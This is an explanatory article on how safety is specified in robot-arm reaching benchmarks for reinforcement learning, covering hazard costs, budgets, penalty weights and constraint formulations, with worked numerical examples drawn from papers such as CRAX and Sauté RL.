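# Robot reaching tasks as safety benchmarks: how safety is specified and what the results show

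## What is a reaching task, and what makes it a safety test?

A reaching task is a control problem in which a robot arm must bring its free end, called the fingertip or end effector, to a target point. In the simplest common version, the arm is simulated and has two rigid links that move in a flat plane. The first link turns about a fixed base, and the second turns about the far end of the first, as a forearm turns about the elbow. The task is a standard exercise in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error.

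In the basic task, any motion that brings the fingertip to the target counts as success, whether or not it is safe. Researchers turn the task into a safety test by marking regions of the workspace as hazards that the arm must stay out of, counting how often it enters them, and setting a limit on the count. When OpenAI introduced its Safety Gym benchmark, it described the kind of accident that motivates such tests. A factory arm learning to assemble widgets may flail at random early in training and could hit people working nearby.

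### The arm, its controls and its observation

The usual reference version is Reacher, an environment (a simulated world with its scoring rules) in Gymnasium, a software library that the Farama Foundation maintains. At each time step, the learning program supplies two torques, or turning forces, between −1 and 1 newton metres, one at the base and the other at the elbow. The program can move the fingertip only by applying these torques, and the simulated physics, including momentum, determines the resulting motion.

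In return the simulator supplies a list of numbers, the observation. The long-standing list has eleven, which the version 4 edition of Farama Foundation's *Reacher* page itemises:

- the cosines of the two joint angles (2 numbers)
- the sines of the two joint angles (2)
- the x and y coordinates of the target (2)
- the angular velocities of the two joints (2)
- the vector between target and fingertip, in three dimensions (3)

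The observation uses sines and cosines instead of raw angles because an angle jumps from 359° to 0° as a joint completes a turn, while its sine and cosine change smoothly. The last of the eleven numbers is always zero because the arm never leaves its plane. The current edition of Farama Foundation's *Reacher* page, version 5, drops that number and lists ten. Both counts are still in use because the Farama Foundation recommends version 5 but keeps version 4 available for reproducing older results. MotrixLab's *Two-Joint Robotic Arm Control* uses a six-number observation, with raw angles and no separate target coordinates. "Reacher" is therefore a family of tasks, and a score means little unless the reader knows which task produced it.

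A policy is the rule that turns each observation into the next pair of torques. It is usually a neural network, which training adjusts until the rule works well. An episode is one attempt at the task, from reset to time limit. In Gymnasium's Reacher, an episode runs for 50 steps of 0.02 seconds, or one simulated second. At reset, the simulator lays the arm almost straight along the x-axis, with a random error of up to 0.1 radian (about 6°) in each joint, and picks a random target in a disc of radius 0.2 m around the base. In version 5, the episode does not end when the fingertip reaches the target, so a good policy must also keep it there.

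### Reward, cost and budget

The reward is a number that the environment returns at every time step, and the learning algorithm tries to make its total as large as possible. In Reacher it is

r = −‖p_fingertip − p_target‖ − 0.1 ‖a‖²

where the p's are positions and a is the pair of torques. The first term is the distance still to go, with a minus sign. The second is a penalty on effort. Suppose the arm lies straight along the x-axis, with its fingertip at (0.2, 0), and the target is at (0.1, 0.1). The distance is 0.141 m, so an idle arm earns −0.141 per step, and full torque on both joints takes off another 0.2.

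The weight of 0.1 needs checking before anyone compares scores. The version 5 page lists it as the default, but the version 4 page shows the squared torques with no weight, although the defaults are effectively the same according to the version history. The difference is large, since with a weight of 1, full torque would incur a penalty of 2 per step, five times the greatest possible distance between fingertip and target.

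Neither term in the reward accounts for the elbow or anything the arm might hit. Researchers therefore add a second number at each time step, the cost, to record unsafe behaviour. The simplest cost is 1 on any step in which the arm overlaps a hazard and 0 otherwise. The cost budget is the maximum total cost a policy may incur per episode and still count as safe. With a budget of 25, a policy passes if the arm overlaps a hazard for 10 steps and fails if it does so for 40, regardless of its reward.

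In practice researchers average the total over many episodes, which makes the budget looser than it sounds. A policy with no contact at all in half of its episodes and 48 steps of contact in the other half averages 24, and passes. (Stricter kinds of limit exist.)

### One fingertip position, two postures

Let θ1 be the angle of the first link from the x-axis, θ2 the bend at the elbow, measured from the direction of the first link, and l1 and l2 the lengths of the links. The elbow is at (l1 cos θ1, l1 sin θ1). Adding the second link gives the fingertip:

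x = l1 cos θ1 + l2 cos(θ1 + θ2)

y = l1 sin θ1 + l2 sin(θ1 + θ2)

If both links are 0.1 m long, which fits the 0.2 m disc of targets, the joint angles (0°, 90°) and (90°, −90°) both put the fingertip at (0.1, 0.1). With (0°, 90°), the first link runs along the x-axis to an elbow at (0.1, 0), and the second points straight up. With (90°, −90°), the first link points straight up to an elbow at (0, 0.1), and the second points right.

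This is not a fluke of the numbers. Squaring the two equations and adding them gives

x² + y² = l1² + l2² + 2 l1 l2 cos θ2

so the position of the fingertip fixes the cosine of θ2 but leaves its sign open. For two equal links, every target strictly inside the disc, apart from the base itself, has two postures that reach it. They are mirror images across the line from base to target.

If a hazard of radius 0.02 m is centred at (0.1, 0), the first posture puts the elbow at the hazard's centre and 4 cm of the arm's 20 cm inside it. The second posture keeps the whole arm at least 8 cm outside the hazard's edge. The fingertip is in the same place in both postures, 8 cm outside the edge.

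A cost that checks only the fingertip is therefore 0 in both postures, while a cost that checks the whole arm is 1 per step in the first and 0 in the second. These are different safety requirements, though both could be described as "the arm must avoid the hazard". The observation distinguishes the two postures (the sines of the joint angles are 0 and 1 in the first, 1 and −1 in the second), so a policy could in principle learn to choose between them, but a fingertip cost provides no training signal for doing so.

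A budget of zero can be the wrong limit. Gymnasium's arm starts nearly straight along the x-axis, which puts its elbow inside this same hazard before the policy acts, so every policy would fail under a zero budget. A small positive budget gives the arm time to move out of the hazard, after which the second posture adds no further cost.

Some published work uses a cost based only on the fingertip. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) built a "position-constrained Reacher" with the eleven-number observation, episodes of 300 steps and a budget of 400. The cost at each step is the square of the fingertip's position, with no term for the elbow or the links. Their stated aim was to keep the fingertip from getting too close to the target, which is hard to reconcile with a cost that grows with distance. The budget is also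 puzzling, because an arm with 0.1 m links would accumulate a cost of only 12 if it stayed fully stretched for all 300 steps. Presumably their simulator uses other lengths or units. Dai and colleagues concede that their constraint settings may lack physical significance. This hardly matters for testing an algorithm, which was their purpose, but it matters a good deal to anyone who takes "satisfies the constraint on Reacher" to mean that the arm keeps its elbow away from hazards.

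### Reach, a task with the cost on the whole arm

One example is Reach, which *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) defines as part of a suite of safety tasks that runs on graphics processors. It uses the two-link Reacher arm, with two torques as the action and the eleven-number observation. The target appears at a random place, and flat hazards are scattered over the workspace, with 4 at difficulty level 1, 7 at level 2 and 10 at level 3. Each episode lasts 200 steps.

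The reward at each step is

r = α (1 − d/d_max)^γ + r_b · 1[d < ε]

Here d is the distance from fingertip to target, d_max is the distance at which the first term falls to zero, and α sets the scale. The exponent γ controls how sharply the reward concentrates around the target. When the fingertip is at half of d_max, the first term is half of α if γ = 1 and an eighth of α if γ = 3. (This γ is unrelated to the discount factor in reinforcement learning, which is often written with the same letter.) 1[…] equals 1 when the bracketed condition holds and 0 otherwise, so r_b is a bonus for every step that the fingertip is within a small distance ε of the target. Unlike Gymnasium's formula, this one does not penalize effort.

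The cost at each step is

c = β Σ_i 1[arm ∩ h_i]

Each hazard h_i that the arm overlaps adds β, regardless of how deep the overlap is or which part of the arm is involved. Overlapping two hazards at once adds 2β.

To detect an overlap, the program checks a set of points along both links, five per link by default. If the points are evenly spaced along a 0.1 m link, ends included, they are 2.5 cm apart, and the link could clip the edge of a 2 cm hazard to a depth of about 4 mm without any point landing inside. This error is small compared with what a fingertip-only cost misses.

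Tomilin and colleagues count a policy as safe when its average cost per episode is below a budget of 25. If β is 1, this budget allows the arm to lie across one hazard for an eighth of the episode. They treat the budget as adjustable and also ran one algorithm with budgets of 15 and 35.

As in version 5 of Gymnasium's task, reaching the target does not end the episode. A competent policy will spend most of the 200 steps with the fingertip at the target, so the arm's posture there determines most of the cost. If the arm arrives after 30 steps and rests its elbow on a hazard for the remaining 170, then with β = 1 its cost is at least 170, nearly seven times the budget, while it still earns the full bonus. With its elbow bent the other way, the arm might earn the same reward with zero cost.

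To estimate roughly how often this happens, we can assume that hazards of radius 2 cm fall independently and uniformly over the 0.2 m disc, and that the arm holds the right-angled posture from the example above. Each hazard has a 1% chance of covering the fingertip. It has about a 7.3% chance of overlapping some part of the arm, because its centre only needs to fall within 2 cm of either link.

| Hazards in the workspace | Chance that the fingertip is in a hazard | Chance that some part of the arm is in a hazard |
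|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4% | 26% |
| 7 | 7% | 41% |
| 10 | 10% | 53% |

The hazards in CRAX may be larger or smaller than 2 cm, which would change all of these percentages, but the gap between the columns comes from the shape of the arm. At the density of level 3, a cost that counts only fingertip contacts would leave out most of the contacts.

None of the eleven numbers in the Reach observation gives the position of a hazard. The arm receives only its own joint state and the target, whereas the spherical rolling robot that Tomilin and colleagues use for navigation tasks receives readings from a simulated range sensor and a set of compasses that point to hazards. A policy for Reach can therefore learn where the hazards are only from the costs it incurs during training, and this works only to the extent that the hazards stay in the same places from one episode to the next. If they moved, two episodes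 with the same target and joint angles could require opposite postures, but the policy would receive identical observations in both. A low cost on Reach can come from a memorised layout or from general caution about where the arm sweeps, but not from detecting a new obstacle, since the observation contains no information about obstacles.

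## Why do researchers test safety on a reaching arm?

A reaching arm that gets no information about its obstacles is an unusual safety test. The most common safety test in simulated physics is navigation, in which a small mobile robot drives to a goal across a floor with hazards on it. Tomilin and colleagues surveyed existing benchmarks and classed four of the five physics-based safety suites, their own included, as navigation suites, though two of the four also have walking and running tasks. They call Safety-Gymnasium, a navigation suite, the most widely used suite for safe reinforcement learning with continuous actions such as torques. Only one of the eight tasks in CRAX uses an arm.

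A reaching arm is one of several common choices for testing safety, and researchers who use it seldom explain why. Readers have to infer most of the reasons from the design of the tasks.

### Cheap training runs

Reaching is quick to simulate. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard learning algorithm that ignores the safety constraint) on Reach for 500 million steps in 13 minutes on a single H100 data-centre graphics processor. At 0.02 seconds of simulated time per step, that is about 116 days of continuous arm movement, or 2.5 million episodes. Soft actor-critic, an algorithm that stores past experience and learns from it repeatedly, took 41 minutes for the same number of steps.

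Short training runs matter because researchers have to repeat them. Each run begins from a random number, the seed, and different seeds can produce quite different policies. On Reach, the first three runs happened to agree so closely that the estimated uncertainty was smaller with three runs than with twenty. A researcher who had done only three runs could not have known that this agreement was a coincidence. Tomilin and colleagues say they want fast simulation so that runs can be repeated, but they say this about the whole suite, so it is an inference that speed is a reason for including an arm.

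Simulation speed is also a weak reason for preferring an arm to a mobile robot. In speed tests of the simulator, a navigation task with a rolling sphere ran at about a million steps per second, and a humanoid with 17 controls ran at about 340,000. Those figures leave out learning time, so they are not directly comparable with the 621,000 steps per second of the PPO run on Reach, but they don't suggest that the arm is unusually fast to simulate.

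The choice of algorithm can matter more than the choice of robot. In *SAMBA*, Cowen-Rivers, Moens and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated Fetch arm on a reaching task with only 5,000 steps of experience, while algorithms that learned without a model of the arm's motion used a million. Training a policy still took up to 12 hours on a desktop graphics card. Their method predicts the arm's motion with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to every prediction, and the computation grows with the cube of the number of data points. They estimated the cost at about £0.10 per trained policy.

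### Putting the hazard in the way

A safety test needs a conflict between the goal and the constraint. If the quickest route to the target avoided every hazard, an algorithm that ignored safety would get a perfect safety score. In a reaching task, the designer can create this conflict with a line or two of geometry.

Cowen-Rivers and colleagues adapted an OpenAI environment in which the Fetch arm moves its end effector to a goal in three-dimensional space. They added an unsafe region centred midway between the starting position and the goal, extending a quarter of the distance between them. If it extends that far in each direction, half of the straight path is unsafe. On a 40 cm reach, that would be the stretch from 10 cm to 30 cm.

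There is a catch in their geometry. They computed the midpoint from the x coordinate alone, and if the region is also bounded only along x, it is a wall across the whole workspace. The arm then has no detour. It must pass through the hazard or stop short of the goal. Their results fit this reading: the SAMBA policy had the lowest safety cost in the comparison on this task and also the lowest return, −2.27 against −0.26 for PPO. (A long detour would lower the return too, so the numbers don't settle it.)

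Two years later Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, a method that adds the remaining cost budget to what the policy observes, did something similar with the two-link arm. They took Reacher from OpenAI Gym, the library that became Gymnasium, and added the cost

l = 100 − 50 ‖x − x_h‖ if ‖x − x_h‖ ≤ 0.5, and 0 otherwise

where x is the position of the arm and x_h is a fixed point at (1.0, 1.0, 0.01). Confusingly, they call this point the target, although it is the place to avoid. The budget is 10 per episode.

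As printed, these numbers can't apply to the standard arm. It reaches only about 0.2 m from its base, so it never gets within 1.2 m of the hazard's centre, and its cost would always be zero. An arm that came that close would incur a cost of at least 75 in a single step, far over the budget. But the unconstrained policy in their experiments had an average cost of 18.15, so the code presumably uses other units for position, cost or both. Dai and colleagues' position-constrained Reacher had a similar mismatch.

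The researchers say they designed the pendulum task's cost to create a trade-off between swinging the pendulum up and keeping it away from an angle of 25°. They give no such reason for Reacher, where the conflict between the goal and safety was mild. The unconstrained policy scored −60.85 on the task, while the Sauté policy scored −61.35 and reduced the average cost from 18.15 to 4.51. The difference of 0.5 in task score is about the size of the standard deviation of the Sauté policy's scores (0.44). A hazard placed by hand where it should interfere with the task can therefore have little effect on the arm's score.

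Researchers can also choose where to put hazards in tasks that don't involve an arm. Sootla and colleagues also fixed the hazards' positions in their navigation tasks, where other researchers place them at random, because they did not want "unsolvable problems" to distort the results.

### Drawing a map of the danger

Whether a two-link arm overlaps a fixed hazard depends only on its two joint angles. A researcher can check every posture at one-degree intervals, 129,600 in all, and mark the unsafe ones on a two-dimensional chart. If an algorithm learns to estimate danger, the researcher can lay its estimate over the chart to see where it is wrong. With 17 joints, the number of postures to check would have 44 digits.

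Cowen-Rivers and colleagues drew maps of roughly this kind. Their algorithm encourages the robot to explore states where removing a single data point from the model changes the prediction a lot, on average across all the data points. This measure is high near existing data, so it steers the robot towards safe states as long as most of the data come from them. The usual alternative is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, which is highest where the robot has not been, including any hazard it has been avoiding. When they plotted both measures with the unsafe region outlined, entropy grew mostly in the unsafe region, while their measure favoured safe states. They report similar results for the Fetch arm.

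However, the clearest of these maps show a pendulum, whose state is just one angle and one velocity, so a two-dimensional map can show all of it. For the more complex systems, the researchers had to project many dimensions onto two, and they caution that visual analysis of such tasks can only give indications.

The two-link arm falls in between. Sootla and colleagues call Reacher closer in nature to the pendulums than to their navigation tasks. The arm's observation has 11 numbers, while those of their two mobile robots have 46 and 56, mostly because of simulated range sensors. But the arm has two angles and two velocities, so a complete map of the states that lead to a violation needs four dimensions. If the elbow is a centimetre from a hazard and moving fast towards it, there may be no torque that stops it in time, yet that state would look safe on a chart of postures alone. The pendulum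 is probably the better choice for anyone who mainly wants to draw the unsafe set.

### Joint angles and workspace

A better argument for the arm is that it can have two kinds of safety limit at once. Its motors turn joints, so some joint angles can be unsafe, as they are for a pendulum. Obstacles stand in the workspace, the physical space around the arm, so parts of that space can also be unsafe, as a patch of floor is for a rolling robot. Neither Tomilin and colleagues nor the two earlier groups give this reason, so it too is an inference.

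Translating a hazard's position into joint angles is not simple, even for two links. In the earlier example, the arm has 0.1 m links and the hazard has a radius of 0.02 m and is centred at (0.1, 0). When the first link points within 11.5° of the x-axis, it overlaps the hazard, so every elbow angle is unsafe. At larger angles, up to about 74° on either side, the first link is clear but the second can still swing back into the hazard. With the first link at 60°, the unsafe elbow angles run from about −108° to −132°. On a chart of the two joint angles, the round hazard becomes a band 23° wide that crosses the entire chart, with a curved wing on each side, and a policy that controls the arm through its joints has to learn this shape.

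Much of the published work makes little use of this. Cowen-Rivers and colleagues use a cost that depends only on the end effector, and Sootla and colleagues likewise reduce the arm to a single position. Such a test is close to a navigation task in which a point with awkward steering has to get past a forbidden region. CRAX avoids this by basing its cost on the whole arm.

### An existing task with known scores

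Reacher and the Fetch task were already standard control problems before researchers added hazards to them. The researchers could start from working code and from tasks that ordinary algorithms were known to learn. If a safe learning algorithm then fails to reach the target, the cause is probably the way it handles the constraint. All three groups built on existing environments, though none of them explicitly gives this reasoning.

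Unconstrained scores also help researchers choose a budget. If an arm incurs a cost of 18 without constraints, a budget of 10 restricts it, but a budget of 20 would change nothing on average. Sootla and colleagues set the budget for their navigation tasks at roughly the average cost of an unconstrained policy.

But the old scores are of limited use. They include reward but no cost, because the original task had no hazards, so researchers have to rerun the unconstrained algorithm on the modified task. Sootla and colleagues did this for Reacher, and Tomilin and colleagues did it with PPO for every task in CRAX. Scores on Reach also can't be compared with the old ones because the reward formula is different.

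Part of the reason is surely habit. Sootla and colleagues say they followed earlier work in designing their environments, and they name SAMBA, which shares four authors with their paper.

### What the simple arm leaves out

The features that make reaching convenient also remove several ways robots do harm. The arm's base is fixed, so it can't fall, whereas a walking robot in CRAX can lose its balance, which ends the episode. The arm moves through free space and picks nothing up, so it can't drop a load or crush an object in its grip.

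The hazards in Reach are flat regions that the arm passes through without any contact force. The cost counts steps of overlap, so a fast collision incurs less cost than a slow one, even though it would be more dangerous to a person. If the end of the arm crosses a hazard 4 cm wide at 0.1 m/s, it overlaps the hazard for about 20 steps. At 1 m/s, it overlaps for about 2 steps and incurs a tenth of the cost.

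Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed 72 papers on safe reinforcement learning published between January 2017 and August 2022, which included 168 experiments. They concluded that researchers rely on toy problems to validate their algorithms, mainly grid worlds, in which an agent moves from square to square. Their counts are more balanced than this suggests. Grid worlds appear in more papers than robot control (26 against 22), but robot control accounts for more experiments (62 against 42). The robots range from Nao, a small humanoid, to helicopters, and the review has no separate count for reaching arms.

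Villalobos-Arias and colleagues also rated how much harm each risk would do in the real world. They found at least one risk with no real-world severity in 36 of the 72 papers, usually because the experiment was an abstract proof of concept. SAMBA, including its Fetch arm experiment, appears only in this no-severity category. The reviewers recommend that researchers keep using shared benchmarks, which make results comparable, but also take on harder problems, including operating real robotic equipment.

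## How is the safety requirement written down?

A specification states what the robot should and should not do, and someone has to write it as a formula before a learning algorithm can keep an arm out of a hazard. Reach combines a cost with a budget for its average. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common ways to write a safety limit, and penalties and logical rules are further options. The choice matters because the same policy can pass under one formula and fail under another.

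### A penalty subtracted from the reward

The simplest specification folds safety into the reward. At each step the algorithm receives

r − w c

where r is the reward, c is the cost and w is a fixed weight. Gymnasium's Reacher already treats effort this way, with a weight of 0.1 on the squared torques. Nothing in the formula limits the cost as such. A policy may incur any amount of it, provided that it earns enough reward to make up for it.

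Suppose an arm has three ways to spend an episode:

| Behaviour | Reward | Cost | Score with weight w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path through the hazard | 100 | 40 | 100 − 40w |
| Detour | 80 | 10 | 80 − 10w |
| Staying still | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The direct path has 20 more reward and 30 more cost than the detour, so it scores higher only if w is below 20/30, or 2/3. The detour has 60 more reward and 10 more cost than staying still, so it scores higher as long as w is below 6. The detour is therefore the best policy for any weight between 2/3 and 6. With a weight of 0.5, the best policy goes straight through the hazard (scoring 80, against 75 for the detour), and with a weight of 7, it stays still.

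This range is wide, with an upper end nine times the lower end, but we could calculate it only because we knew all three rewards and costs in advance. In a real learning task, those numbers emerge from training, so the designer has to find the weight by trial and error.

A weight that keeps the cost within budget on one version of a task can also fail to do so on another. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO on Reach with the cost subtracted from the reward at a weight of 1. The average cost per episode, which reflects the amount of contact, was 19.8 with 4 hazards, within their budget of 25. At the same weight, it was 51.4 with 7 hazards and 36.4 with 10.

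### A budget for the average cost

The usual alternative keeps reward and cost apart. It starts from the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. ("Markov" means that nothing earlier affects those probabilities.) A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost and a budget d, and the problem becomes

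maximise E[Σ γ^t r_t] subject to E[Σ γ_c^t c_t] ≤ d

E is the average over all episodes the policy could produce. The discount factors γ and γ_c are slightly below 1, which makes later steps count for less. If the cost is 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere, and later steps are not discounted, the constraint limits the average number of unsafe steps per episode.

If the cost budget is 25, the direct path in the example exceeds it and the detour stays 15 below it. The best policy picks one of the two paths with equal probability at the start of each episode. Its average reward is 90 and its average cost is exactly 25.

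Wachi and colleagues list far more algorithms for this kind of limit on total cost than for any other kind. They say it is popular because total cost has the same mathematical form as total reward. An algorithm that can estimate one can therefore estimate the other, and a weighted sum of the two also has this form.

The example also shows how the budget affects reward. Between budgets of 10 and 40, each extra unit of budget adds 2/3 of a unit of reward, because the policy can take the direct path a little more often. Below 10, the policy has to mix the detour with staying still, and each extra unit adds 6. Cutting the budget from 10 to 5 therefore loses 30 units of reward, while raising it from 10 to 15 gains only 3.3. Tomilin and colleagues saw a similar asymmetry when they trained one algorithm with budgets of 15, 25 and 35. Tightening the budget from 25 to 15 lowered the reward by much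 more than loosening it to 35 raised it.

The written definition and the published score don't always match. In CRAX, the formal problem discounts the cost, but the reported costs are plain sums. With CRAX's discount factor of 0.99, 25 steps of contact at the end of a 200-step episode add 25 to the reported cost but only about 4 to the discounted cost. The formal problem also requires the policy to stay within the budget from every starting state, whereas the score is an average over 128 evaluation episodes. If a policy reaches nine targets out of ten without contact and incurs a cost of 170 on the tenth, its average cost is 17. It passes the test, even though it violates the formal requirement by exceeding the budget whenever the arm starts with the tenth target.

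### Can a penalty do the work of a budget?

No fixed weight makes the half-and-half policy the single best choice. The direct path is best when the weight is below 2/3, the detour is best between 2/3 and 6, and staying still is best above 6. At exactly 2/3, the direct path and the detour both score 73.3, and so does every mixture of them, including one that goes through the hazard in 99% of episodes. The critical weight would also be 2/3 for a budget of 15 or 35, so the designer's intended budget can't be inferred from it.

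In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues found the same difficulty in a small monitoring task. A robot moves between a base and two regions. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to base. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. Tossing a fair coin at every choice solves the problem, since the robot then spends exactly a third of its time in each place.

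The two requirements could instead be written as weighted rewards, with each visit to the base earning 1. If a visit to each region earns less than 1, the best policy returns to base as often as possible, which is half the time. That leaves half the time for the two regions, which together require two thirds. If one region earns more than 1 and more than the other, the best policy goes there and stays. If both earn exactly 1, every policy scores the same. No choice of weights would force an algorithm that maximises the total reward to find the coin toss.

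However, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show that, at the right weight, the optimal constrained policy is always among the policies that maximise the weighted reward, and they rely on an earlier proof that the two problems have the same optimal value. In the arm example, the best score at a weight of 2/3 is 73.3. Adding back the value of the budget, 2/3 × 25 = 16.7, gives 90, which is the reward of the half-and-half policy. The right weight therefore gives the highest reward available within the budget, but it doesn't determine which of the tied policies to use.

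The proposed solution is to keep adjusting the weight while the robot operates. The weight rises after an episode that goes over budget and falls after one that stays under. In the arm example, the direct path exceeds the budget by 15 and the detour falls 15 below it, so the weight would move back and forth across 2/3 in equal steps and the arm would alternate between the two paths. The average cost would settle at the budget of 25, even though the policy at any given moment uses only one of the paths.

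A more general result comes from Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. They ask whether any reward that depends only on the current state and action can rank all policies in the order a given task requires. They care about the whole ranking because training on a complicated robot rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also compare mediocre policies correctly.

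One formulation of a constrained task ranks any policy that meets the limit above any policy that misses it. It ranks policies that meet the limit by reward, and the others by how close they come to meeting it. A proof shows that no single reward of this kind reproduces that ranking, except in degenerate cases where every policy meets the limit or the two measures rank policies identically.

In the arm example, no weight on cost produces the required ranking. A policy that takes the direct path in 51% of episodes and the detour in the rest has a reward of 90.2 and a cost of 25.3. It is just over budget, so it has to rank below staying still, which requires a weight above 2.77. But a policy that splits episodes evenly between the two paths is within budget and earns more reward than always taking the detour, so it has to rank above the detour, which requires a weight below 2/3. Skalse and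 Abate also prove that if any single reward could produce the required ranking, some weighted sum of the original rewards could too, so no other single reward works here either.

A penalty may still be enough for a safety test, where the designer may want only one particular policy. Skalse and Abate themselves point out that if that policy makes no random choices and depends only on the current state, some reward will make it optimal. The half-and-half policy sends the arm through the hazard in every other episode, and an engineer who asked for a safe arm would surely prefer the detour every time. An ordinary penalty selects the detour over a wide range of weights.

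However, an ordinary penalty can also miss a sensible policy. If the detour's reward drops from 80 to 30 and nothing else changes, the detour beats the direct path only when w is above 2.33 and beats staying still only when w is below 1, so no weight makes it the best choice. With a cost limit of 25 per episode, the detour is still the best choice, because it earns 10 more than staying still and the direct path exceeds the limit.

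A different penalty solves this problem. It subtracts nothing for the first 25 units of cost, then a flat 100 when the running total exceeds 25. The direct path now scores 0, staying still scores 20 and the detour scores 30. This works only if the policy can observe the running total, because otherwise identical postures would earn different rewards for a reason the policy can't see. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) develops this idea.

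That paper's method adds the accumulated cost to the state and reduces the reward when the policy breaks the constraint. It can handle limits on the average cost, the probability of a violation, and the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost of the worst few per cent of episodes. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's theorem, which concerns rewards that depend only on the original state.

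The best argument for a budget is therefore that it is easier to specify in practice. A designer can limit contact to 25 steps without knowing anything about the reward, but needs to know the rewards for the direct path and the detour to make sense of a weight of 2/3.

### Two policies with the same average

Average cost doesn't show how the cost is spread over episodes. Suppose episodes last 200 steps and each step in contact with a hazard has a cost of 1. Policy A touches a hazard for 10 steps in every episode. Policy B has no contact in 95% of episodes and stays in a hazard for all 200 steps in the other 5%. Both have an average cost of 10, so both meet a mean budget of 25.

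One stricter requirement limits the probability of any contact at all:

P(contact at some step) ≤ ξ

Wachi and colleagues call this a joint chance constraint. It limits the probability that an episode includes any contact, regardless of how long the contact lasts. With the limit ξ set at 10%, policy A fails because it makes contact in every episode, while policy B passes because it makes contact in only 5% of episodes.

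Another option is to apply the budget to each episode separately:

P(Σ c_t ≤ d) = 1

Mathematicians say such a condition holds "almost surely", meaning that exceptions have probability zero. With d at 25, the results are reversed. Policy A passes because it never uses more than 10, and policy B fails because it goes far over budget in one episode out of 20. Sootla and colleagues argue for this form with the example of landing a plane, where a 99% chance of success may not be enough.

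Writing C for the total cost of an episode, the verdicts are:

| Requirement | Formula | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost of at most 25 | E[C] ≤ 25 | Pass | Pass |
| Contact in at most 10% of episodes | P(C > 0) ≤ 0.1 | Fail | Pass |
| Cost of at most 25 in every episode | P(C ≤ 25) = 1 | Pass | Fail |
| No contact | P(C = 0) = 1 | Fail | Fail |

Which policy is safer depends on how the hazard causes harm. If a single touch contaminates a sterile tray, policy A ruins every tray and policy B ruins one in 20. If the hazard is a hot surface that damages the arm only after long contact, policy A may do no damage. Conditional value at risk fits the hot-surface case better because it rates policy A as safer. Over the worst 5% of episodes, policy A's average cost is 10 and policy B's is 200.

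A limit on the average number of contact steps per episode can guarantee a limit on the probability of contact, but only crudely. Wachi and colleagues show that the probability of any contact is never greater than this average, so a designer could guarantee contact in at most 10% of episodes by setting a mean budget of 0.1 steps. Policy B would exceed that budget by a factor of 100, although it easily meets the 10% limit. Researchers accept this excess strictness because the probability of any violation is hard to optimise directly. A mean budget of 1 or more guarantees nothing about the probability of contact, since even a policy that makes contact in every episode could meet it.

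A per-episode budget is also hard to verify. A policy that exceeds its budget in 1% of episodes has a 28% chance of staying within it for 128 evaluation episodes in a row. Even if none of the 128 episodes exceeds the budget, the true failure rate could be as high as 2.3% at the 95% confidence level.

To train a policy for such a budget, Sootla and colleagues track the remaining budget, z. Without discounting, z starts at d and falls by the cost of each step. The policy observes z along with the state of the arm, so it can learn to move more cautiously as the budget runs out. The reward is unchanged while z is at least zero. Once z is negative, the reward is minus infinity, which rules out any policy with a real chance of exceeding the budget.

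A computer can't train on infinite penalties, so Sootla and colleagues substitute a large finite number and prove that the solution approaches the intended one as that number grows. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) instead adjusts the reward at each step by the change in a smooth function of the remaining budget, and this adjustment stays bounded.

In practice the penalty may not be large. Tomilin and colleagues used −1 in their version of Sootla's method. When they tried −20 on Reach, the average cost fell from 12.1 to 7.9, but the reward fell from 24.8 to −135.3. They scored every method, including this one, on its average cost, so their results don't show how many episodes went over budget.

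### Limits at every step

The strictest formulas in the survey apply at each moment:

P(c_t ≤ ξ) = 1 for every step t

If the cost is 1 for contact and 0 otherwise, any threshold ξ below 1 forbids contact entirely, and a threshold of 1 always allows it. Limits of this kind are more useful for quantities that vary by degree, such as speed, force or depth of overlap. The threshold can also change during the episode. Wachi and colleagues mention speed limits that change along a road. Similarly, a designer could let the arm move at up to 1 m/s in open space but only 0.1 m/s near a hazard. This would catch fast collisions, which add little to a count of contact steps.

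A budget for each episode is a special case of a changing limit on the cost of each step. If an arm has used 20 of its 25 units, the next step may add at most 5. Checking every step against the remaining budget is the same as checking the total at the end, because costs are never negative.

A weaker version limits the average cost at each step, taken over many episodes, and it can give surprising results. If a budget of 25 is spread evenly over 200 steps, the limit is 0.125 per step. Policy B is in contact in 5% of episodes at any given step, so its average cost is 0.05 at every step and it passes. If policy A always makes contact during the same ten steps, as the arm swings past the hazard, its average cost at those steps is 1 and it fails.

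Wachi and colleagues say that a budget for the average total can always be rewritten in this step-by-step form. This holds only if the threshold at each step is the average budget that remains, which depends on what the policy has done so far. Nobody could write those thresholds down before training, and a list fixed in advance, such as 0.125 at every step, would be a different requirement.

Limits on actions are the easiest to enforce, because the program chooses the action and can check it before the arm moves. For the torque limits in Gymnasium's Reacher, the cost in the notation above is the size of the torque and the threshold is 1. A torque limit says nothing about where the arm goes, however, and even a small torque can produce a high speed if it acts for long enough. To keep the elbow out of a hazard, the program has to predict what each torque will do. (A component that checks proposed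 actions and changes unsafe ones is known as a safety filter.)

How a program applies a torque limit can also affect the reward. Tomilin and colleagues compared two implementations of a four-legged walking task. One restricted every action to the permitted range before using it. The other let the policy propose torques outside the range, calculated the effort penalty from the proposed values, and then clipped them to the range. At the start of training, the first version scored about −10 and the second about −175, but the gap closed as training went on.

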